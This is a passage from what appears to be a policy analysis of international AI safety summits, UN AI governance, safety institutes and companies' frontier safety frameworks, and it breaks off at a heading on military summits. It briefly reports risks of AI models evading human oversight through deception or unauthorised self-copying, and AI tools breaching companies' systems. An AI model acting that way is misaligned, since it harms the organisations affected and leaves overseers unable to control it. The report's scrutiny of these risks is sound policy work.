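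The chair's summary also gave the UK a place to record ideas that lacked general support. It lists eight topics under the heading "more ambitious policies" for later summits to take up. Suggestions included putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, presuming some models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, and letting governments test models early in training. The summary attributes the first idea to "multiple participants" without naming any, so readers cannot tell which governments supported it.

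A third document shows that China could support a text issued by the chair. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) lists China among the countries that agreed to back an international review of frontier AI research, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The review would summarize existing research and make no policy recommendations. This was a modest request, and every government at the summit agreed to it.

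### What Seoul added

The parties to the leaders' Seoul Declaration were the same ten countries and the EU named in the Bletchley testing statement six months earlier. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the governments' three texts. The leaders' declaration is general and describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Its annex expresses a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety among "key partners", but does not define them.

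The ministers' statement the next day had far more signatories but was more specific about the dangers. Ministers recognized that a model might pose severe risks if it could help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

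Brazil, China and Ireland signed at Bletchley but are not on the ministers' list, although the EU, which includes Ireland, is. Mexico and New Zealand are also on it. China attended in person and joined the discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, adds that China did not rule out future participation and later signed the text in Paris. Its absence from the ministers' list evidently did not end its participation in the summits.

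The same UK press release announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. In the statement itself, the countries planned only to work on proposals and relied on the next host to keep the subject on the agenda. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that by January 2025 France had added tracks on topics such as the future of work and culture. They worried that a wider scope would draw in many more companies and entangle the summits in broader regulatory disputes.

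The most demanding text from either summit came from companies. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen developers promised to publish a safety framework setting out how they would assess and control severe risks. Each would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The companies could change their approach, but promised to explain publicly why.

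Each company signed for itself, so none could block the others. The hosts could also add names afterwards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition in February 2025, days before the Paris summit.

### The institutes and the science report since then

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute is part of the government's science department and has outlasted the Conservative government that created it. Its Labour successor announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026), which reports the funding, describes the institute as testing the most powerful models before release. The access problem of 2024 therefore seems to have eased, at least in part.

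The institute can do some of its work without anyone's agreement. For example, it has tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese models that anyone can download and run, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found that they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing unreleased models, however, depends on companies' cooperation or on a law that compels it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. An organization that relies on voluntary access presumably has reason to be careful about joining those calls.

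The American counterpart has changed more. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said a US AI Safety Institute would put into practice a risk framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. Her announcement added detail to a commitment President Biden had already made, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Both countries have dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, though their governments still test models for dangerous abilities.

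In August 2026 the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking capabilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). A White House official did not immediately explain how the government would report the results. A month later the administration had still not published its testing framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Government testing has thus survived a hostile change of administration in the United States, but it is less clear whether the Bletchley plan to share results with other countries has.

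The Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that in mid-2024 the international network's members planned to meet in San Francisco later that year, and that South Korea pledged to create its own institute. But leaders in Seoul had given the network no secretariat, budget or rules of membership. Its work depends entirely on what the national institutes choose to contribute, so policy changes in a few capitals could weaken it.

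The science report has continued well beyond its original mandate of a single report before the next summit. An interim version was ready for Seoul, where ministers resolved to support further reports, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appeared in February 2026. So it passes the test of renewal. It also had institutional support from the start, because the UK had promised to provide the secretariat.

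The International AI Safety Report's influence on governments is harder to judge, since it was designed to inform policy without recommending any. The 2026 edition cites research on whether companies keep their voluntary commitments, which gives officials some means of checking the promises made in Seoul. The report's continued publication does not prove that every government that backed the idea in 2023 still supports it, because Bengio and his fellow academics can keep writing without a particular government's approval.

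### Did the companies keep their promises?

The simplest part of the pledge was to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the original sixteen companies had failed to meet every component of their promises. METR, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, later counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty companies that had signed by then (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It lists IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarized its existing practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

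*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Getting Chinese companies to sign had widened participation but had not produced the frameworks. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and France's Mistral still had no published framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

The figure of twelve out of twenty also overstates what Seoul achieved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks before the summit, and the drafters of the commitments took inspiration from those frameworks. So at most nine of the other seventeen signatories can have written a framework because of the pledge. The first three pledged to do what they were already doing, much as von Stein found with countries that accepted the IMF's payments rules.

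An earlier set of promises shows a similar pattern. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on pledges they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The six highest scorers all received at least 66% and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on carrying out such commitments. Companies that signed early generally scored higher than those that signed later. The two main groups of signers had both had more than 15 months to comply, so the researchers suspected that the early signers' business practices already fit the pledges better.

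The quality of the Seoul frameworks varies widely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another scored risk governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

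The researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was close to meeting, and they scored what companies had written, which might be better or worse than what the companies do. Their organization, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. But a company that copied the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Many companies left costly decisions open, especially about when to pause development, by using phrases such as "may consider".

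There is less evidence on whether companies follow what they write. Stelling and colleagues mention one clear failure, when xAI released Grok 4 without the usual public report on its evaluations, though it had promised to share such results. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is following its framework, and recommended independent reviews. Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission them. Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures had made its models safe.

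Several companies have since weakened their promises. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from one of its danger thresholds and allowed itself to justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that it would add little to the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although both companies had promised in Seoul to explain revisions.

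In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and published its reasons at length. This kept the promise to be open about changes, but the change itself is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not contain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own, and that some companies now made a pause conditional on what competitors did.

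For that index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic's overall C+ was the highest grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the approach penalizes companies that release their models openly. The weakening of the pause pledges is harder to dispute in that way, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

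Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have expected this pattern. Publishing a document requires little sacrifice, and most signatories did it. A company that paused while a rival carried on could lose its market position, and no signatory could punish another for breaking its commitments.

Governments have since added some enforcement. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Velasco and colleagues credited the summit commitments with giving the European code something to build on. This is the best example so far in AI of a voluntary text leading to firmer rules. The European code may even lead Mistral to produce a framework, since the company signed the code despite never publishing the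 one it had promised in Seoul.

The Californian approach gives a company's lawyers a reason to make its framework vaguer, because the company can be fined for breaking it. Companies could then largely comply with promises that require little of them, unless regulators also set a minimum for what a framework must contain.

### Consensus or money?

The Bletchley Declaration led to little by comparison. Governments met again in 2024, as promised, and New Zealand joined the declaration that October. But the signatories created no institution and set no later deadline. They also looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but the next one was called the AI Seoul Summit, without the word "safety".

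The other cases don't fit well with the idea that texts last longer when they need no general consensus. The science report had the widest backing of anything agreed at Bletchley, and it is still coming out. The testing plan came from a small group of friendly governments and willing companies, yet most of the developers concerned were slow to provide access. The network also began with a small group, and it was given hardly any formal structure.

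Money and staff explain the results better. The UK paid for an institute and a report secretariat, and both were still producing work in 2026. Nobody had a budget or a mandate to finish the ministers' thresholds. Large AI companies already employed people who could write a safety framework, and publishing one could help them with recruitment and regulators. Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that the summit series relied heavily on hosts' ability to organize events quickly and secure commitments, and that later hosts might not have the same expertise in AI safety.

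They also gave the summits themselves some credit. They argued that having heads of government attend encouraged companies to give safety a higher priority, and that regular meetings turned early discussions into firm commitments. Their evidence includes a workshop with organizers of the first summits, who knew the events well but also had reason to see them as successes. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's primary authors, is now a director of the UK institute and signed de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that role. The point about deadlines is still plausible, since xAI's first framework dates from February 2025, the month the Seoul promise fell due.

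Governments pay for what they already want, so funding is not a wholly separate explanation either. The UK might have set up its institute without a summit, and the American one grew out of a domestic commitment. The summits may only have led the institutes to open sooner, or made it more embarrassing to close one later. Two summits and a handful of texts are too little evidence to separate these possibilities reliably.

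The hosts also had American participation, which later hosts could not count on. Their group of eleven parties left out China, but the United States has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a testing plan among them could reach most frontier development. The plan depended on signatures from the Biden administration, which left office three weeks before the Paris summit.

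## Paris and New Delhi: a refused text and a reframed one

The AI summits moved away from safety before any government had refused a text. France chose the name AI Action Summit for the third summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025 with India as co-host. "Action" mostly meant adopting AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. President Emmanuel Macron wanted the meeting to convey optimism and bring in investment, and France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The larger crowd helped attract investors but made consensus much harder to reach.

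People who worked on AI risk still came. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in the field, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants had to organize their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room.

### The Paris statement and the two refusals

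The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out six priorities, including wider access to AI, competitive markets, good jobs and environmental sustainability. Nine countries launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, called for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", but did not mention catastrophic harm.

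All EU governments had approved the statement by 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). France probably had little room to change the wording in Paris, since those governments would have had to approve a new version.

A published list of signatories has 57 countries, including China, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia. The list also includes the UN, the European Commission and private bodies such as the AI company Hugging Face, which may be one reason reported totals differ. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs.

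The United States did not sign and, according to the Law Gazette, declined to give its reasons. The best public evidence of them is Vice President Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and said AI must stay free of "ideological bias" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). CSIS wrote that the Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that report is right, France met only the first demand, since the statement refers to the UN several times and has "planet" in its title.

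Britain gave almost the opposite reason. Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the UK agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little to address harder questions about national security. The UK signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Some safety advocates also thought the text was too weak, and the Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign it because it was vague.

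Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, questioned the British explanation, saying it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open opportunities to work closely with the United States. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

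Judging by their stated reasons, the two governments wanted incompatible changes. Stronger language on governance and security might have satisfied Britain, but it would have given the United States another reason to refuse.

### New Delhi: the same text, more names

India organized the next summit around seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. It also opened the event to the public. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that about 300,000 people could attend and calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

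The short declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. Most sections make a general statement about the benefits of AI and then note or recognize an initiative, such as a platform for sharing successful uses of AI or a set of principles on retraining workers. Even the closing paragraphs, where a summit text would usually set out next steps, promise only "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles" and further cooperation.

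India had been expected to publish the declaration on Friday, 20 February, but released it a day later. That Friday, its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 signatories had joined and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February differs from the final version only in small corrections, so India used the extra day to collect names. That draft was already marked "revised", so any serious bargaining over the wording must have happened earlier, in private.

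The reported totals differ but can be reconciled. AFP counted 86 countries when the declaration came out. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, gave a total of 88 because it included international organizations. The list published by India's embassy in Belgrade has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. That list includes Bangladesh, one of three late signatories that the Indian government announced on 24 February. It omits the other two, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which appear in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Adding them brings the total to 91 signatories, made up of 89 countries and two organizations.

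The New Delhi list has 32 more countries than the published Paris list. It added 39 countries, but seven from the Paris list are missing from it, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand. It isn't clear why, but Nigeria and South Africa are two of Africa's largest economies, and they did not sign a text that India had written with developing countries in mind.

Most of the new signatories, such as Fiji and Paraguay, have no part in building the most advanced AI. By the UN scientific panel's estimate of supercomputing power, the countries that signed in Paris had at most a quarter of the total, while the New Delhi signatories, which include the United States, had at least 90%. The United States therefore accounts for almost all of the gain in participation, measured by how much of the problem the members control.

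The day before India published the declaration, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also advised other governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that gave up national self-determination. He welcomed the change from "safety" to "action" to "impact" in the summits' names but doubted it was much more than "cosmetic". On the same day, the United States and India issued their own declaration, which promised an approach to AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

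Kratsios could reject global governance and still accept the summit text, because the text includes no global governance and never uses the word "governance". MeriTalk noted that the text's language on industry-led measures and policies that enable innovation matched positions the Trump administration already held.

### What each host took out

The table compares the three summits on the points that matter most for AI risk.

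| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No mention of catastrophe; risks to "information integrity" | No specific risks; "potential security aspects" need more study |
| Testing | Government testing planned in a separate statement by ten countries and the EU | No new plans | No government testing; a shared collection of tools and benchmarks |
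| Developers | Encouraged to be open about dangerous capabilities | No new duties; earlier voluntary commitments noted | No duties; "industry-led voluntary measures" recognized |
| Follow-up | A science report and another summit in 2024 | The UN dialogue and panel; observatories on energy and jobs | "Continued cooperation", with no date |
| Countries | 28, plus the EU | 57 on the published list | 89 |

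The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm". AFP's report, carried by Khaleej Times, described the declaration as cautious about dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the text mentions neither.

France dropped the warning about catastrophe, but the United States still refused to sign. India then dropped the praise for Bletchley and Seoul, the references to the UN, and the language on human rights, gender equality and global governance. It kept the environment only as a matter of energy efficiency, with an emphasis on cheaper systems and the growing demand for power. So the last changes before the United States signed mostly concerned subjects other than extreme risk, on which there was little text left to remove.

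American pressure does not explain all of this. Both hosts wanted to promote their own technology industries, and France had broadened the agenda by January 2025, the month President Trump returned to office. India expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years. Tallberg's argument that chairs use their control of the agenda to favour the outcome they prefer fits both summits well. Without a record of the negotiations, outsiders cannot tell how many of India's changes the United States asked for and how many India would have made anyway.

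India's text also added subjects that many governments cared about more than frontier risk. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) praised the summit's attention to health, farming and education as a useful corrective to debates about existential risk and competition between companies. For a government mainly concerned with access to AI, the New Delhi declaration may be better than Bletchley's. But it covers a largely different subject, so its 89 signatures don't show wider support for what 28 countries accepted in 2023.

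Companies' commitments changed in the same way. In Seoul, companies had agreed to set limits on severe risks. The first of the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments is to help produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second concerns how well AI works in under-represented languages. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that the new commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk.

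Britain's signature is the hardest to explain. It had rejected the Paris statement as too vague on global governance and too weak on national security, yet a year later it signed a text with nothing on global governance and one mild sentence on security. The government may have preferred a weak declaration with the United States to a slightly stronger one without it, or it may have found it easier to refuse in Paris when Washington was refusing too. Either way, the United States got a text closer to its own position after refusing, while Britain, which had objected that the Paris text was too weak, signed a weaker one. That supports the critics' worry that a state can gain by refusing to sign, but perhaps only if the others need that state.

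### What the American signature is worth

Brookings found the American endorsement noteworthy because the Trump administration had criticized many multilateral organizations and withdrawn from several. It saw the signature as a possible sign of some openness to voluntary cooperation from an administration that opposed binding rules and new international bodies. Brookings also saw safety work continuing in the more practical form of testing and standards, and noted that the renamed American institute still convened the international network of safety institutes.

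Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the American signature, telling AFP it showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda. Kak called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted governments to build binding laws on them.

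DFRLab criticized the declaration for having no enforceable safety standards and no shared research agenda. It was more struck that the declaration did not mention the UN's new scientific panel or the dialogue due to begin in Geneva a few months later, both of which the Paris signatories had explicitly backed. DFRLab conceded that the earlier summits had not been designed to produce binding standards either, and had focused on practical results such as the British institute.

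Events since February 2026 allow only a partial test of these views. Some of the initiatives behind the declaration do have content. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, 24 countries endorsed a working group's guiding principles on retraining workers. That is only about a quarter of the declaration's signatories, even though endorsing the principles created no legal duty. Another group wrote a framework for the Trusted AI Commons, the collection of tools and benchmarks, starting from the observation that countries broadly agree on principles for responsible AI but often lack the means to put them into practice. It is much harder to establish whether the tools have changed how any government or company behaves. The declaration has no deadlines and does not ask anyone to report.

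The American record since then partly fits the Brookings view. The voluntary hacking tests that the administration settled in August 2026 are the kind of measure the declaration recognizes. But they followed security breaches by AI tools, and the administration had already preferred voluntary arrangements. The signature probably reflected an existing policy, as with many of the countries in von Stein's study. The administration also does not welcome all voluntary cooperation. In New Delhi Kratsios accused the UN dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", even though the dialogue cannot bind anyone. The openness that Brookings detected seems to depend on the subject as well as the legal form.

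Kak accurately describes the text as generic. It is harder to infer from the list of signatories that industry approves of the agenda, because the EU signed too, and it has the most extensive AI law of any signatory. Signing did not oblige the EU to weaken that law. To show that the declaration did harm, critics would need to find a government that gave up a stronger measure because of it, or a later host that treated it as the most other governments would accept. The second is plausible but can't be checked before the next summit.

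Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Perrigo quoted, was more pessimistic. He argued that companies build frontier systems almost entirely in the United States and, to a smaller extent, China, so other governments have little leverage and no way to force a global conversation. If he is right, the number of signatories matters very little. China signed in both Paris and New Delhi, though it was almost absent from the New Delhi summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. The United States and China have now accepted the same text, but it requires nothing of either.

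### Proposals for a more durable series

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies, but the series continued.

Other proposals would keep the summits but change how they work. In their 2025 memo for the Oxford Martin School, Velasco and colleagues argued that the series had to move from improvised meetings to a more formal structure. Their six recommendations covered matters such as who hosts, who attends, who sets the agenda and what kind of secretariat supports the work. In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that the series had grown but still relied on informal rules, an agenda driven by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, which they thought limited its long-term effect on policy. They again argued for two tracks of participation and a more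 durable secretariat, and called for coordinated agenda-setting and additional technical meetings.

The two tracks are meant to stop the growing public event from crowding out sustained work on frontier AI. Bletchley came close to this arrangement with its broad declaration and narrower testing statement. A host could still hold a trade fair and collect 89 signatures for a general text, but agreements on dangerous capabilities would not all have to fit into that text.

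After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that combining extreme risk, economic growth and diversity in one meeting would produce "watered down" results, and he argued that safety and security needed their own processes. He expected the United States to accept a narrow focus on the most advanced models more easily, because it would not require broad regulation across society. New Delhi seems to support his prediction about a mixed agenda, but his prediction about American support is less certain, since Kratsios also attacked policies focused on "speculative risks". A narrow text on hacking, which the administration already tests for, would probably have a better chance than one on losing control of AI.

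A permanent secretariat could keep a record of earlier promises and follow up on them. It would also cost money and take some control of the agenda away from hosts, who have used it to advertise their own industries. Governments waiting to host have little reason to give up that control.

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, about a month after the UN dialogue's second session in New York. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). This puts a word missing from the New Delhi text back on the agenda. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, in charge of achieving the summit's objectives. It is also encouraging preparatory events and consultations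 open to researchers, companies and civil society.

The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), and Japan has expressed interest in a later summit, so the series passes the test of renewal. Switzerland also wants partnerships and initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Council promised that sponsors would have no influence on the agenda or the political outcomes. Its cost estimate of about 6 million Swiss francs covers only the main event, so any initiative that continues afterwards will need separate funding.

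## The UN AI dialogue and the military AI summits: summaries, votes and partial sign-up

In New Delhi, India got the United States to sign a text that gave it little to object to. Governments at the UN and at a separate series of summits on military AI have tried to go ahead without waiting for everyone to agree. The chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance wrote a summary, the General Assembly voted on the members of its scientific panel, and the military summits invited willing governments to endorse a text.

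### A summary planned from the start

The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the panel in one resolution on 26 August 2025. It adopted it by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so the United States did not force a vote.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose each Dialogue's main topics and draft a summary of it. Governments had decided almost a year before the Geneva meeting of 6 and 7 July 2026 that they would not negotiate a text there, so the summary that followed did not signal a breakdown. South Africa, by contrast, issued a summary when G20 finance ministers failed to agree in Cape Town.

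They left that for the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The resolution combines a chair's summary with a delay in the harder work of reaching agreement, but it sets a date for that work and makes the co-chairs responsible for it, whereas the New Delhi declaration did neither.

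At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, a month after the resolution, Michael Kratsios of the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as alone in pushing back, and interprets his remarks as a sign of doubt about voluntary compacts too. Five months later, however, the United States signed a voluntary compact in New Delhi. China strongly supported the UN process and sided with developing countries, warning against leaving AI governance to a club of wealthy nations.

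CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* explains that many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue wanted it at the UN because every state has a seat there. Kratsios objected to the feature its supporters valued most, so changing the title or softening a few verbs would probably not have won him over.

The United States came to Geneva anyway. Tanner and colleagues report that it took part "at the working level", sending Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Because there was no text to sign, the administration could attend without committing itself to anything. That is the main advantage of planning a summary in advance, but it is also the main weakness, since the other 162 delegations did not have to commit to anything either.

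### How the co-chairs described agreement and disagreement

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* carries an extract in which they wrote that they had "observed four areas of emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds great promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit. The third is that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

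"Observed" attributes the finding to the co-chairs, and "emerging" lets a government deny that it has reached the position. The co-chairs are also modest about the UN's role, calling it a "distinctive convening platform", which is weaker than a regulator.

They wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). This phrase covers most of the subject and doesn't identify any government. To learn who disagreed with whom, a reader has to go to the statements that delegations made in Geneva.

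EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares some of them, and the comparison suggests that the co-chairs overstated the third area of convergence. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Nor did those by Japan, Türkiye and a group of countries promoting AI capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The omissions do not necessarily mean opposition, since the speeches were short and every member state had let pass a resolution that lists human rights among the Dialogue's subjects. Still, the co-chairs seem to have found convergence on a point that many governments did not raise. In a negotiated text, those governments would have had to accept the sentence or ask for its removal.

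Severe risks are not among the four areas, although participants raised them. At the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, one of four thematic sessions, co-chair Rebecca Finlay recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to a United Nations transcript. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists the "red lines" that civil society groups wanted in the summary, including a prohibition on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The Dialogue co-chairs' list of convergences includes no prohibitions or baselines for frontier models. The list is only one part of the document, so it indicates where the co-chairs saw governments moving together, not everything they heard.

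Governments' priorities help to explain the list. The organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk! likewise identifies universal access to AI as the theme most likely to produce commitments, and notes that the statements contained very little about which forum should prevent AI development from endangering peace or security.

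Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argued in September that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists. If she is right, the talks in New York need governments willing to put safety ahead of something else they want more than they need new ideas about safety. The Geneva consultations suggest that most governments are not yet willing to do that.

### The vote on the scientific panel

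The resolution made the panel easier to obstruct than the Dialogue because the General Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people after an open call. If the Assembly had required consensus, one government could have blocked all the appointments without disputing a scientific finding. Instead, the Assembly approved the members by a vote, over American opposition.

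The vote gave the panel time to work, and in July 2026 the panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva. Its joint leaders were the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. This warning is stronger than any statement about risk in the four areas of convergence, and no government had to approve it.

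Van den Bossche's worry that an outvoted minority will not comply hardly applies here, because the panel places no obligations on governments. Its members serve in a personal capacity, it reviews existing research, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The co-chairs stayed well within those limits and declined to recommend any policies, because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. A vote on what governments should do, as in health diplomacy, is a harder test of voting as a method.

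The limits on the panel also restrict what the majority won. An administration that opposed the appointments can ignore the findings without consequence. The panel cannot make companies disclose anything, and most frontier laboratories are in the country that lost the vote. Experts convened by Brookings that month complained that outsiders can see little of these laboratories' internal risk management beyond what the companies choose to publish. The panel has the same problem because it synthesizes existing research.

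After its defeat, the United States still sent Strickland to Geneva, where the panel presented its report, so losing didn't drive it out of the process. The defeat may not have changed American conduct much, since the administration had been hostile to the UN's role from the launch and remained so.

### The military summits

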